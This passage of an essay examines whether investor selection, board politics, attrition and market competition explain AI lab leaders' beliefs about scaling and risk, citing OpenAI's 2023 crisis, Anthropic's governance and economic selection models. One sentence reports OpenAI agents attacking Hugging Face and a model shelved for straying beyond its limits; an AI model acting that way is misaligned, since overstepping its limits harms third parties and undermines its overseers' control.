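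These studies measured personality rather than opinion. Someone who comes to think their employer may help kill everyone has a stronger reason to resign than someone who is less sociable than their colleagues. The model may therefore fit AI labs better than it fits ordinary companies, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Why promotion may favour the overconfident

In 2008 the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor published a model in which overconfident managers are more likely to become chief executive, even though the board is doing its best for shareholders. An overconfident manager, in their sense, is one who underestimates risk. The model works as follows:

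1. The board can't observe managers' ability directly, so it judges them by the results of their projects.
2. Results depend on luck as well as ability, and luck matters more in a risky project.
3. Managers dislike risk. Those who see the risks accurately choose safer projects, while overconfident managers unknowingly choose riskier ones.
4. The manager with the best result gets the job. Risky projects produce more very good results and more very bad ones, but a manager who comes last loses nothing that a manager who comes second would have won.

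In an invented example, ten equally able managers compete, and three of them are overconfident. Everyone's results are normally distributed with the same average, but the standard deviation is twice as large for the overconfident three. One of those three comes first about 57 per cent of the time, although they make up only 30 per cent of the group.

This can benefit shareholders. A risk-averse manager who judges risk accurately will turn down some projects that are worth doing. A little overconfidence corrects for that, but too much leads to bad investments. In the model, the board dismisses chief executives who prove extremely overconfident or extremely timid, so those who remain tend to be moderately overconfident.

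There is some evidence that boards favor overconfident leaders. *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) found that busy or entrenched boards, which may mistake luck for skill, were more likely to appoint overconfident CEOs. But *Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2021) studied 2,603 assessments of candidates for top management posts and found that those with greater general ability and interpersonal skills were more likely to be hired. Venture capitalists also say they value ability most.

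Chief executives seem to be unusually optimistic. In *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions*, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013) gave personality tests to sitting executives and compared the results with published norms. Chief executives were much more optimistic than the general population and much more willing to take risks than people of a similar age. According to *Study*, a summary from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, 80 per cent of American chief executives were "very optimistic", compared with 65 per cent of chief financial officers. Only 5 per cent of chief financial officers thought they were more optimistic than their chief executive.

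Graham and colleagues also found that risk-tolerant chief executives were more likely to run fast-growing firms. Companies may have picked people with these traits, or executives may have acquired them on the job. Either would leave optimists in charge, and the researchers could not tell which had happened because they tested everyone only once.

It is also unclear how far any of this applies to the heads of AI labs. The tests measured optimism about life in general, and a hopeful person can still think that AI may end in catastrophe. The managers in Goel and Thakor's model misjudge the risk to their own projects, which is closer to overconfidence about scaling than to complacency about extinction. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all helped found the labs they run, so none of them got the job by competing with other managers. The model may apply better to the executives below them and to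 their successors.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) quotes the board as saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and reports its claim that this hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. Investors had no vote. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, under a structure Altman had helped design.

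Investors and staff could still leave, or threaten to. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three more departures, including research director Jakub Pachocki's. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Good Morning America reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return. TIME adds that venture capitalists also applied pressure and that staff held valuable shares in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion.

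Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, lost their seats, while Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, kept his, according to The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024).

The episode shows that people who can withdraw their money or skills from a lab can decide who leads it, even when the law gives that choice to someone else. But it is evidence of selection on beliefs only if the staff and investors wanted Altman back because of what he thought about AI, such as how fast to build it. The dispute wasn't openly about that. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for the company and found, according to OpenAI's published summary, that the board had not acted out of concern about safety or "the pace of development". According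 to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the review also concluded that the directors had been free to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI commissioned that review and released only a summary, so better evidence would be useful. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive during the crisis, provided some. Two months earlier he had said that he wanted AI development to slow to a fraction of its speed, so he would have had good reason to sympathise if the directors had removed Altman for going too fast. But he wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear's tenure ended after about three days because of the wish to have Altman back, and we know of no objection to his views on slowing AI that contributed to it.

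Further evidence came in May 2026, when former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had been thinking of removing Altman for at least a year (Republic World, *OpenAI Showdown*). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Altman denied being dishonest.

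The testimony therefore supports the reason the board gave at the time. The witnesses spoke under oath, though all of them had fallen out with Altman and Sutskever now runs a rival company. Sutskever also said that he changed sides and signed the letter asking for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. He could have done that while still believing everything in his memo. Altman's supporters had similar reasons to want him back, whatever they thought about the speed of AI, because employees stood to lose their shares and Microsoft its investment.

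Candour and safety are not entirely separate, because a board can't supervise safety if it gets bad information. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The crisis may also have changed the mix of beliefs on the board without anyone intending it. Toner and McCauley were both known for taking the dangers of AI seriously, and TIME wrote that their replacements seemed better suited to a high-growth company than to a lab worried about powerful AI. Any such change would be small and limited to one board, but it would resemble the earlier example, in which investors looked only at experience and still changed the share of founders with a certain belief.

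### People who left over safety, and people who didn't

Resignations are more direct evidence, since people often say why they are leaving. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) says that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because of disagreements about safety. The table lists three later departures for which safety was a stated reason. Jan Leike's words come from TIME, and NDTV reported Jacob Coxon's resignation.

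| Who | Left | Reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, vice president of research, and six colleagues | OpenAI, 2020–21 | Disagreements about AI safety | They founded Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | OpenAI, April 2024 | He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AGI approached | He founded a group that forecasts AI progress |
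| Jan Leike, co-leader of the team studying how to control superhuman AI | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | He joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over his work |
| Jacob Coxon, researcher | Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill all humans | He left before his shares had vested |

Kokotajlo and Coxon were researchers rather than executives, so their departures say less about who leads the labs. They are good evidence of sincerity, however. Coxon left before his shares were fully his, and Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he believed that refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. (The company later said that it would not take the shares back.)

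Sutskever did not give safety as his reason for leaving OpenAI, though he is often counted among those who left over it. When he resigned in May 2024, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and that he was moving to a project that meant a lot to him personally. That project was Safe Superintelligence, so he may have had doubts he kept to himself. Pachocki, who had resigned over Altman's removal, replaced him as chief scientist. Because Sutskever had voted for the removal, the change might have been selection for loyalty, but Pachocki was director of research and an obvious candidate anyway.

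Other senior people gave reasons for leaving that had little to do with pace. Schulman followed Leike to Anthropic in August 2024 because he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but he said that OpenAI had supported that work. Murati left in September to explore her own ideas and founded Thinking Machines Lab. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish.

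The reasons people give for leaving are not always the real ones. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Some of the polite explanations from that period probably conceal worries about safety. But people often leave young companies. By the end of 2024, eight of OpenAI's eleven co-founders had left, and most of them had not mentioned safety. Outsiders can't show that worried people leave faster, because they don't know how many equally worried people stayed.

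Several of these people also went straight to another frontier lab or founded a company to build advanced AI. Suppose two labs each have ten leaders, including four who are worried about safety, and three of the worried leaders move from the first lab to the second. The worried share falls from 40 to 14 per cent at the first lab and rises from 40 to 54 per cent at the second, but it stays at 40 per cent across the two labs. Schneider's model can therefore hold within each company without changing the industry's mix of beliefs. That mix would change if worried people left the labs altogether, as Kokotajlo did, or never joined them.

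### Anthropic's founders and their votes

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still at the company when it went public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* names them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If each had independently had a 10 per cent chance of leaving every year, the chance of all seven staying for five years would have been about 2.5 per cent.

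The founders' decisions were not independent. The seven had already left OpenAI together over a disagreement, so colleagues who disagreed with them had presumably stayed there. Much of the attrition in Schneider's model may have happened before Anthropic existed. Each founder also had about $20 billion at stake at the offer price, based on the share counts in Financial Express, which include some options. A founder with private doubts about the company would have had good reason to stay, even after promising most of the money to charity.

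OpenAI's crisis alarmed Anthropic's backers. TIME reports that investors and clients spent that weekend asking Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and that he told them it could not. How right he was depends on the company's two special shares.

The founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide, and Amodei cannot do so alone. The other share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. The table lists what the founders and the trust can each block.

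| Event | Can the founders' vote stop it? | Can the trust stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders try to vote out one of the other three directors | Yes | No |
| A buyer proposes a merger that needs shareholders' approval | Yes | Probably, through the directors it elects |
| The trust replaces its own four directors | No | It makes the decision |
| The board dismisses the chief executive | No, though founders help to choose three directors | Yes, if it replaces the directors in time |
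| Investors refuse to buy new shares | No | No |
| Staff leave for a rival | No | No |

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. But the trust elects a majority of the directors, and boards ordinarily choose the chief executive, so it could remove him through them. If Israel's reassurance meant that no board could ever remove Amodei as OpenAI's removed Altman, it was too strong. If a board did try, the staff and the big computing suppliers could resist much as they did at OpenAI, since neither special share obliges anyone to stay.

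*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the listing, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. The founders' new share makes it harder for outside investors to overrule or abolish the trust. If doing so still needs a majority of the general vote, the public shareholders' 49.9 per cent is not enough. But the founders' share is a majority by itself, so the trust may depend more on the founders' goodwill than on investors'.

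The trust also selects leaders, and it has no financial reason to prefer growth. It could protect a leader who gave up revenue for safety, or remove one who took too many risks. So far its choices don't suggest much interest in people who oppose building AI. When it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic said that he shared its "conviction" about how much AI could do for health. Companies often say such things about new directors, but this is also an example of the pattern Schneider described, in which similar people attract each other.

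Because investors cannot vote the founders out, the selection term in the Price equation shrinks towards zero for the people at the top, and the mix of beliefs among them can change only if they change their minds or leave. Until then, the beliefs that got through earlier funding rounds stay in place. At Anthropic these include serious worry about AI and confidence in scaling, and a shareholder who wanted a less worried leader could not vote one in. Meta's shareholders cannot vote out Mark Zuckerberg, who worries much less about AI, because he controls most of the votes.

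This protection covers a leader who becomes more cautious after the money has come in, as well as one who becomes less cautious. But it covers only those who stay, because only continuing founders have a vote. An Anthropic co-founder who came to think the company should stop, and resigned over it, would apparently leave the decision to the others.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that this arrangement will end once most of the co-founders have left and their special share is gone. Anthropic's directors will then divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms. Companies have often used such a structure to slow down hostile takeovers, because an outsider who wins one year's election gains only about a third of the seats. After that change, investors would have more say over who leads the company than they do now, though the trust would still elect most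 of the board as long as it kept its share.

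## Whether competition rewards true beliefs

AI leaders may hold growth-compatible beliefs because the beliefs are true. This is the strongest reply to the selection argument, partly because it could be true even if investors and competition favoured founders who expected scaling to work. On this view, those founders earned their success by being right, while people who disagreed built worse models, ran out of money and left. The survivors' agreement would then be a reason to believe them.

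According to the market selection hypothesis in economics, competition removes people who act on false beliefs and leaves those who act on true ones. Economists have proved this under some conditions and found counterexamples under others. Some of AI leaders' beliefs meet the conditions for the proofs much better than others.

### Competition as a filter

The hypothesis grew out of a defence of economic theory against critics who complained that real managers know far too little to maximise profits in the way textbooks assume. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that the surviving firms may look well chosen even if none of their managers knew what they were doing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will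 soon be. Observers might call the drivers who are still moving far-sighted, even though they were only lucky.

Lasting a long time doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss no longer has the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who interviewed only the players in the lead might well conclude that they were skilled.

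Alchian argued that a firm must make a profit to survive, and that it only has to do better than its actual competitors to make one. He thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to "venturesome and lucky" people rather than careful ones who collect facts.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists can treat firms as if they maximised their returns because firms that behave that way prosper and the others lose resources. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) quotes a passage in which he allowed one exception, that a losing business can carry on if outsiders keep adding resources.

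Frontier labs come close to that exception. They are funded partly by investors, and OpenAI still makes large losses, so their survival so far is better evidence of what investors expect than of whether the business is profitable. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that when some investors have false expectations, the fate of the firms they back depends on the fate of those investors. It therefore matters whether investors who forecast well outlast those who forecast badly.

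Neither Alchian nor Friedman thought that competition acts directly on beliefs. If one founder trains larger models because she has studied the evidence, and another does so to beat a rival he dislikes, they buy the same computers and earn the same profit.

### When accurate forecasters win

In the simplest model that Blume and Easley describe, people bet on a series of independent events and invest the same fraction of their wealth each time. Let the event be a yearly rise in demand for computing power, with a true probability of 60 per cent (an invented figure). One trader knows this, while an optimist believes 80 per cent. Each divides her money, in proportion to her beliefs, between a security that pays only if demand rises and one that pays only if it doesn't. They start with equal wealth. After a typical decade, with six rises, the accurate trader's wealth divided by the optimist's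 is

(60/80)⁶ × (40/20)⁴ ≈ 2.85

After fifty such years the ratio is about 187 to 1, and market prices reflect almost only the accurate trader's beliefs. The traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's confidence in two rival theories would. Market prices in this model therefore adjust to evidence from past events, but only events on which people can settle their bets.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a more general version, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended it. Both results require complete markets, in which people can bet on every outcome, and Blume and Easley's also requires that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. Someone must hold correct beliefs and be as patient as everyone else. If nobody is right, the least wrong of the equally patient traders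 wins and prices stay wrong. The results also describe the very long run. Even in the example, the accurate trader has only 74 per cent of the wealth after ten years, roughly as long as OpenAI has existed.

Patience matters because people who save more grow richer. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

log β − Σ p log(p/q)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which measures patience, p is the true probability of each outcome, and q is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero for someone with correct beliefs and grows as beliefs get worse. A trader whose index is lower than another's ends up with a vanishing share of the wealth. The optimist's error lowers her index by about 0.105. But if she reinvests 95 per cent of her wealth each year while the accurate trader reinvests 85 per cent, the difference adds log(0.95/0.85), or about 0.111, to her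 index relative to the accurate trader's. Her index is then the higher of the two, so the accurate trader's share of the wealth shrinks towards zero.

Something similar can happen to companies. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that pays the dividends that maximise its owners' expected return will almost surely go bankrupt eventually, because it keeps too little in reserve to survive a run of losses. Young AI labs reinvest nearly all their money, which partly explains their growth, whatever their leaders believe.

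Optimists can also win when nobody can bet against them. Blume and Easley give an example with two traders who buy an asset that doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, and the other thinks it triples. Given the preferences assumed in the model, the accurate trader saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. Both earn the same return on their savings, so the optimist's wealth grows faster. Although they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has only about 2.5 per cent of the total by the tenth period. She has made no mistake, because she preferred to spend more along the way. Blume and Easley say that in a more complicated version, adding securities that let her bet against the optimist would reverse the result. People who doubted a private AI lab were in the accurate trader's position, because they could decline to invest but had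 no easy way to profit from being right.

Growth weakens the hypothesis further. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that it holds if either total resources or traders' relative risk aversion stays within bounds, but not much beyond those cases. In *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, Muraviev (2012) largely supports the hypothesis but finds that less risk-averse investors outlast the rest in a growing economy. In some of his cases, an investor who wrongly dismisses a useful public signal as noise outlasts one who trusts it too much. These are models of whole economies, so they apply only loosely to a single industry.

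The best-known challenge came from the economists Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann. In 1990 they showed that noise traders, who trade on false beliefs, can earn higher average returns than accurate traders because they take more risk. They held the number of noise traders fixed in that model, so they couldn't show whether noise traders would survive. In 1991 they argued that noise traders who underestimate risk could come to dominate a market as a group, even though most of them individually fall behind. They assumed that the noise traders' own buying doesn't affect prices and that there are enough of them for individual luck to average out.

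An invented example shows how a group can win while most of its members lose. 320 bold founders, who underestimate risk, and 320 cautious ones each start with a company worth $1 million. Each year, a cautious company grows by half, while a bold one has an equal chance of quadrupling in value or shrinking to a fifth. The table gives the average result for the bold companies after five years.

| Good years | Companies | Value of each |
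|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | $1,024 million |
| 4 | 50 | $51 million |
| 3 | 100 | $2.6 million |
| 2 or fewer | 160 | Less than $0.2 million |

Each cautious company is worth $7.6 million by then, which puts it ahead of 260 of the 320 bold ones. But the bold companies hold 84 per cent of all the wealth, and ten of them hold two-thirds of it. Anyone who studied the ten richest founders would find that they all underestimated risk.

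Blume and Easley reject the 1991 argument. In their own model, for any fixed number of traders, every noise trader's share eventually falls towards zero, so the group's share must fall too. The same would happen in the example. A bold company typically has one good year and one bad year out of two, which leaves it with 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 of its value, so over enough time nearly all bold companies lose almost everything. The objection seems right about the long run. But many AI companies were founded within about the last decade, which is closer to the example's first five years. A few very successful companies could easily lead the industry now even if their approach to risk would ruin them over a century.

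### When overconfidence spreads

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models contests rather than markets. Two individuals can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it and loses nothing. If both claim it, each loses c and the stronger one gets the prize. Everyone misjudges their rival's strength to some extent, and claims the prize only if they think they are stronger. The types that do best then spread, either through survival or because others copy them.

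The outcome depends on the ratio of the prize to the cost (r/c). When all errors of judgement are the same size, overconfidence takes over the population if the ratio is above 3/2. Between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and a population of accurate individuals is stable only if errors are small. Below 1/3, underconfidence can take over. When errors follow a normal distribution, overconfidence takes over at a ratio above about 0.7, and accuracy is stable only at one exact ratio. The threshold for overconfidence is lower still if winners bear less of the cost than losers. Greater uncertainty about rivals favours greater overconfidence, and Johnson and Fowler expect a lot of overconfidence around new and complex technologies.

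Overconfident founders might well do best in the race to build advanced AI, because the prize is enormous and their rivals' strength is uncertain. But this result depends partly on the simple way individuals in the model decide whether to compete. Suppose a founder has a 30 per cent chance of beating a rival for a prize worth 10, at a cost of 2. On average she gains 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 by competing, so she should compete even though she is probably weaker. Individuals in the model who judge their strength accurately stay out because they never calculate this average gain, and overconfidence helps by correcting their excessive caution. A founder who can do the calculation has a reason to compete without being overconfident.

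The belief that spreads in this model is also about one's own strength, not the dangers of AI. The cost c falls only on those who compete. A catastrophe that is equally likely and equally harmful to a founder whether or not she competes makes both choices worse by the same amount, so adding it to the model would not change the result.

### The record of the scaling bet

Confidence in scaling has faced the hardest test of the five growth-compatible beliefs. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models' errors in predicting text fell smoothly as computing power, data and model size increased. Four of those researchers, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, later helped found Anthropic. Nobody knew how far the trend would continue, or whether better predictions would make a product worth buying. A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was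 more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor and could attempt many tasks when given only a few examples.

If scaling had failed, the labs that bet on it would have lost customers to cheaper models that were nearly as good. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI each had annualized revenue of at least $50 billion by autumn 2026. Their early investors made a great deal of money and could put it into similar bets, much as the market selection hypothesis predicts.

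So confidence in scaling is probably common among AI leaders in large part because the belief is true. The selection explanation can still be right, because competition can select a belief for being true, but investors need not have favoured this belief for a bad reason.

Revenue is a limited test of beliefs about scaling because it also depends on new research ideas, better data and good sales teams. A company can also have high revenue and still lose money, as OpenAI has. Inflection AI's leaders believed in scaling too, and the company raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to train large models. Less than a year later, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, so belief in scaling alone can't explain which companies succeeded.

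Past sales also can't establish whether demand many years from now will support the computing contracts Anthropic has signed. They show that earlier increases in scale helped to produce valuable models, but Ilya Sutskever, one of the people who did most to establish scaling, has already begun to look for approaches beyond it.

Even complete success would say little about whether anybody should build superhuman AI, since critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky also expect scaling to work.

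### Beliefs that competition tests badly

AI leaders' forecast that others will build the technology anyway has held up well, as several new labs have entered the field since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. But competition didn't reward them for being right, because a founder who entered wrongly expecting rivals would have had the market to herself and probably made more money. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If three founders each enter only because they expect the other two to, all three turn out to be right. Competition also can't show whether a careful builder improves matters, because nobody sees what would have happened without her.

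Competition favours the belief that slowing makes sense only if everyone slows together, whether or not it is true. A lab that slows alone may lose customers to its rivals, even if its restraint makes the world much safer. Anthropic's experience suggests that this loss can be small. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, even though it held back its Mythos model for much of that time. But Anthropic may be unrepresentative, because a more cautious lab without such growth might not have survived.

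The belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks depends partly on values, which no market can settle. Revenue measures what customers will pay, but not any harm to people who bought nothing or any benefit to customers beyond the price.

Before any catastrophe, smaller incidents partly test the belief that builders can manage the risks. OpenAI lost time and probably revenue when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again when it later shelved a model that strayed beyond its limits. A lab whose models misbehaved constantly would also lose customers. But these incidents test whether builders can manage current models. The main dispute is about much more capable models, and both sides can expect years of fairly small incidents before it is settled.

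*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) shows why a disagreement like this can last. It studies people who hold a theory but will switch to a rival if the rival fits the evidence much better. They can still keep a false theory permanently if it correctly predicts the results of what they do. For example, extreme pessimism about the stock market is more likely to persist than extreme optimism, because pessimists stay out and learn nothing, while optimists invest and gradually discover the truth. People who bet on AI revenue learn from their results, as those optimists do. But until models reach a certain level of ability, someone who thinks AI will always be manageable expects the same results as someone who thinks it will stop being manageable past that level.

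Market shares can't help settle the dispute if the labs share the risk. Suppose two labs start at equal size, and one triples in size each year while the other only doubles because it spends more time on safety. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys both. They have a 73 per cent chance of surviving three years (0.9³). If they do, the faster lab is 27 times its original size and the slower one 8 times, so the faster lab has 77 per cent of the market (27/35).

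With a yearly risk of 50 per cent, the two labs would survive three years only one time in eight, but whenever they did, the faster lab would still have 77 per cent of the market. Survivors would therefore see the same market shares at either level of risk. If the slower lab's caution reduces the danger, it gains no advantage over its rival, because both labs are equally protected.

The result changes if the risk falls on the faster lab alone. For example, it might have a 10 per cent chance each year of a security failure that ruins it and leaves its rival unharmed. After three years, it would have 77 per cent of the market in 73 out of 100 such industries and be gone from the other 27. After ten years, it would survive in only 35. Competition removes reckless labs in this case, but slowly, and an early observer would usually find the reckless lab ahead. Investors who cared only about average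 growth would prefer the faster lab until its yearly risk reached one in three, when its average growth would equal the slower lab's (3 × 2/3 = 2).

The risks from AI are partly private and partly shared. A lawsuit or a stolen model mostly hurts the lab responsible, so competition gives leaders some reason to take such risks seriously. Extinction is the extreme shared risk. A pessimist who was right about it could never win the optimists' money, so for beliefs about extinction, which matter most, the market can't be complete in Blume and Easley's sense.

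### How much an outsider should learn from leaders' agreement

Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that builders can and can't manage the risks of AI. She then learns that the leader of a frontier lab thinks they can. How far this should move her depends on how likely the leader would have been to think so if it were false. If selection is strong, the answer might be 85 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if it were true. By Bayes' rule, her new credence is

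0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53

The leader's opinion has moved her by only three percentage points. The table compares this with other invented cases, all starting from 50 per cent.

| Who holds the belief | Chance they would if it were true | Chance they would if it were false | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab leader, on a belief nobody has tested | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |
| A less selected expert | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73% |
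| An unselected person who knows little | 0.55 | 0.45 | 55% |
| A lab leader, on a belief competition has tested | 0.95 | 0.30 | 76% |

The last row is closer to scaling. If bigger models had been no better, many of the leaders who bet on them would have lost their companies or changed their minds, so the survivors' belief in scaling is evidence for it. Outsiders can also look at the models and the revenue themselves, so they hardly need the leaders' opinion.

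Less selected experts are hard to find on questions about AI. AI Impacts noted that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, so even academic researchers have been through some selection. People further from the field have been through less, but they also know less about AI, and the table shows that an independent opinion is of little use if it is poorly informed.

Agreement among the ten leaders is weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would be, because they have read the same papers and hired from the same group of people, and several have taken money from the same investors. If each had made up their mind separately, their agreement would raise the outsider's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. Given these shared influences, the right figure is somewhere between 53 and 75 per cent.

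*An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (Innocenti and Rozzi, 2026) offers some support for trusting a consensus that has survived competition. In its simulations, people who interpret new evidence in the light of the average belief survive better than others, because selection removes inaccurate people and so keeps the average near the truth. Innocenti and Rozzi assume that more accurate people are more likely to survive. That assumption is reasonable for investors judging a company's earnings, but it is in doubt when leaders judge the chance of a shared catastrophe.

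Even effective selection can make a group's average belief less accurate. Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that a market which leaves only the most accurate forecaster loses the benefit of opposite errors cancelling out. If the true risk is 10 per cent, and two forecasters put it at 5 and 14 per cent, their average of 9.5 per cent is closer than either estimate. A market that removed the worse forecaster would leave an estimate of 14 per cent.

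A leader who disagrees with the others is much more informative. In the first row of the table, a leader would reject the belief with probability 0.05 if it were true and 0.15 if it were false. Hearing a leader say that builders can't manage the risks should therefore lower the outsider's credence in the belief from 50 to 25 per cent. Few leaders say this, and those who come to think it may leave before saying it.

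In this calculation, selection weakens leaders' testimony but doesn't make their belief less likely to be true. The outsider ends at 53 per cent, slightly above where she began, so she would be mistaken to conclude that the risks are unmanageable just because selection explains why leaders deny it. Selection also doesn't weaken arguments that others can check. If a lab publishes an experiment showing that a safety method works, readers can examine the data and other researchers can repeat the test. But labs still decide which experiments to fund and which results to publish.

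### Selection among critics of AI

The same test applies to people who warn about AI. An organisation funded by donors who fear AI is unlikely to hire someone who thinks the danger is small, and a researcher who comes to think so has little reason to stay. If staff at Yudkowsky's donor-funded Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a 0.95 probability of believing the risks are unmanageable when they are, and 0.85 when they aren't, then hearing one of them say so should also raise an outsider's confidence in the claim only from 50 to 53 per cent. Nobody has measured these probabilities for critics or for lab leaders, so the example can't show which group is more strongly selected for its beliefs.

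Pay alone can't easily explain the critics' worry, since donors to AI safety have far less money than the labs' investors, and many technically able critics could earn much more at a lab. But a group can select its members for their beliefs without paying them well. Yudkowsky is a partial exception to this pattern. He set out in 2000 to build superhuman AI and later decided it would be dangerous, at a time when hardly anyone was paying people to worry about it.

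Critics who are wrong about catastrophe can also keep their positions through years without one. If they never specify a date, they can go on predicting disaster, and donors may go on funding them. Critics who have never worked with the models may also be like Ba's pessimistic investors, who stay out of the market and so never see the evidence that would change their minds. The prediction that scaling would soon stall was easier to test, and so far the evidence has mostly gone against it. Some of the people who made it still have a large audience, because readers and conference organisers don't always select for accuracy.

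Geoffrey Hinton's warnings are probably less affected by this kind of selection, because he became famous for building the technology before he became alarmed about it. But he is one of thousands of experienced researchers, and journalists are more likely to contact the frightened ones. An outsider would learn more from the proportion of these researchers who share his view.

An opinion that goes against the speaker's own group is better evidence than agreement within either group. Suppose a lab leader has a 40 per cent chance of calling the danger serious if it is, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. An outsider who thought serious danger 50 per cent likely should raise that to 67 per cent on hearing the leader's warning. Amodei has given this warning repeatedly. His deserves a little less weight, because Anthropic's first investors chose the company partly for its founders' worry, and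 the same warning would be more surprising from Mark Zuckerberg.

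## Selection compared with motivated reasoning in individuals

Selection could leave the AI industry led mostly by people with growth-compatible beliefs even if none of them ever misread the evidence. But people do misread evidence in their own favour, and it takes very little to make them do it. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that randomly assign people's interests. Because participants don't choose their side, selection can't explain why the two sides come to believe different things.

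### Bargainers and debaters

In one well-known series of experiments, pairs of volunteers read the same 27 pages from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a road accident. One volunteer plays the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each guesses how much a judge who read the same papers awarded, and earns a small reward for guessing well. The pair then has half an hour to settle, and each side loses $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without agreement. The judge awarded $30,560, according to *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997).

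Two people with the same papers and the same reward for accuracy should make similar guesses. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that in the original 1993 experiment, students playing the motorcyclist guessed that the award would be $14,527 higher, on average, than those playing the driver did. The two sides differed by $17,709 on what would be fair, more than half the actual award.

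A 1995 follow-up, described in the MIT lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), varied only when people learned their role. Some learned it before they read the papers, and others only after they had read them and written down their guesses. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The hypothesis was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to distort an unbiased estimate they have already made.

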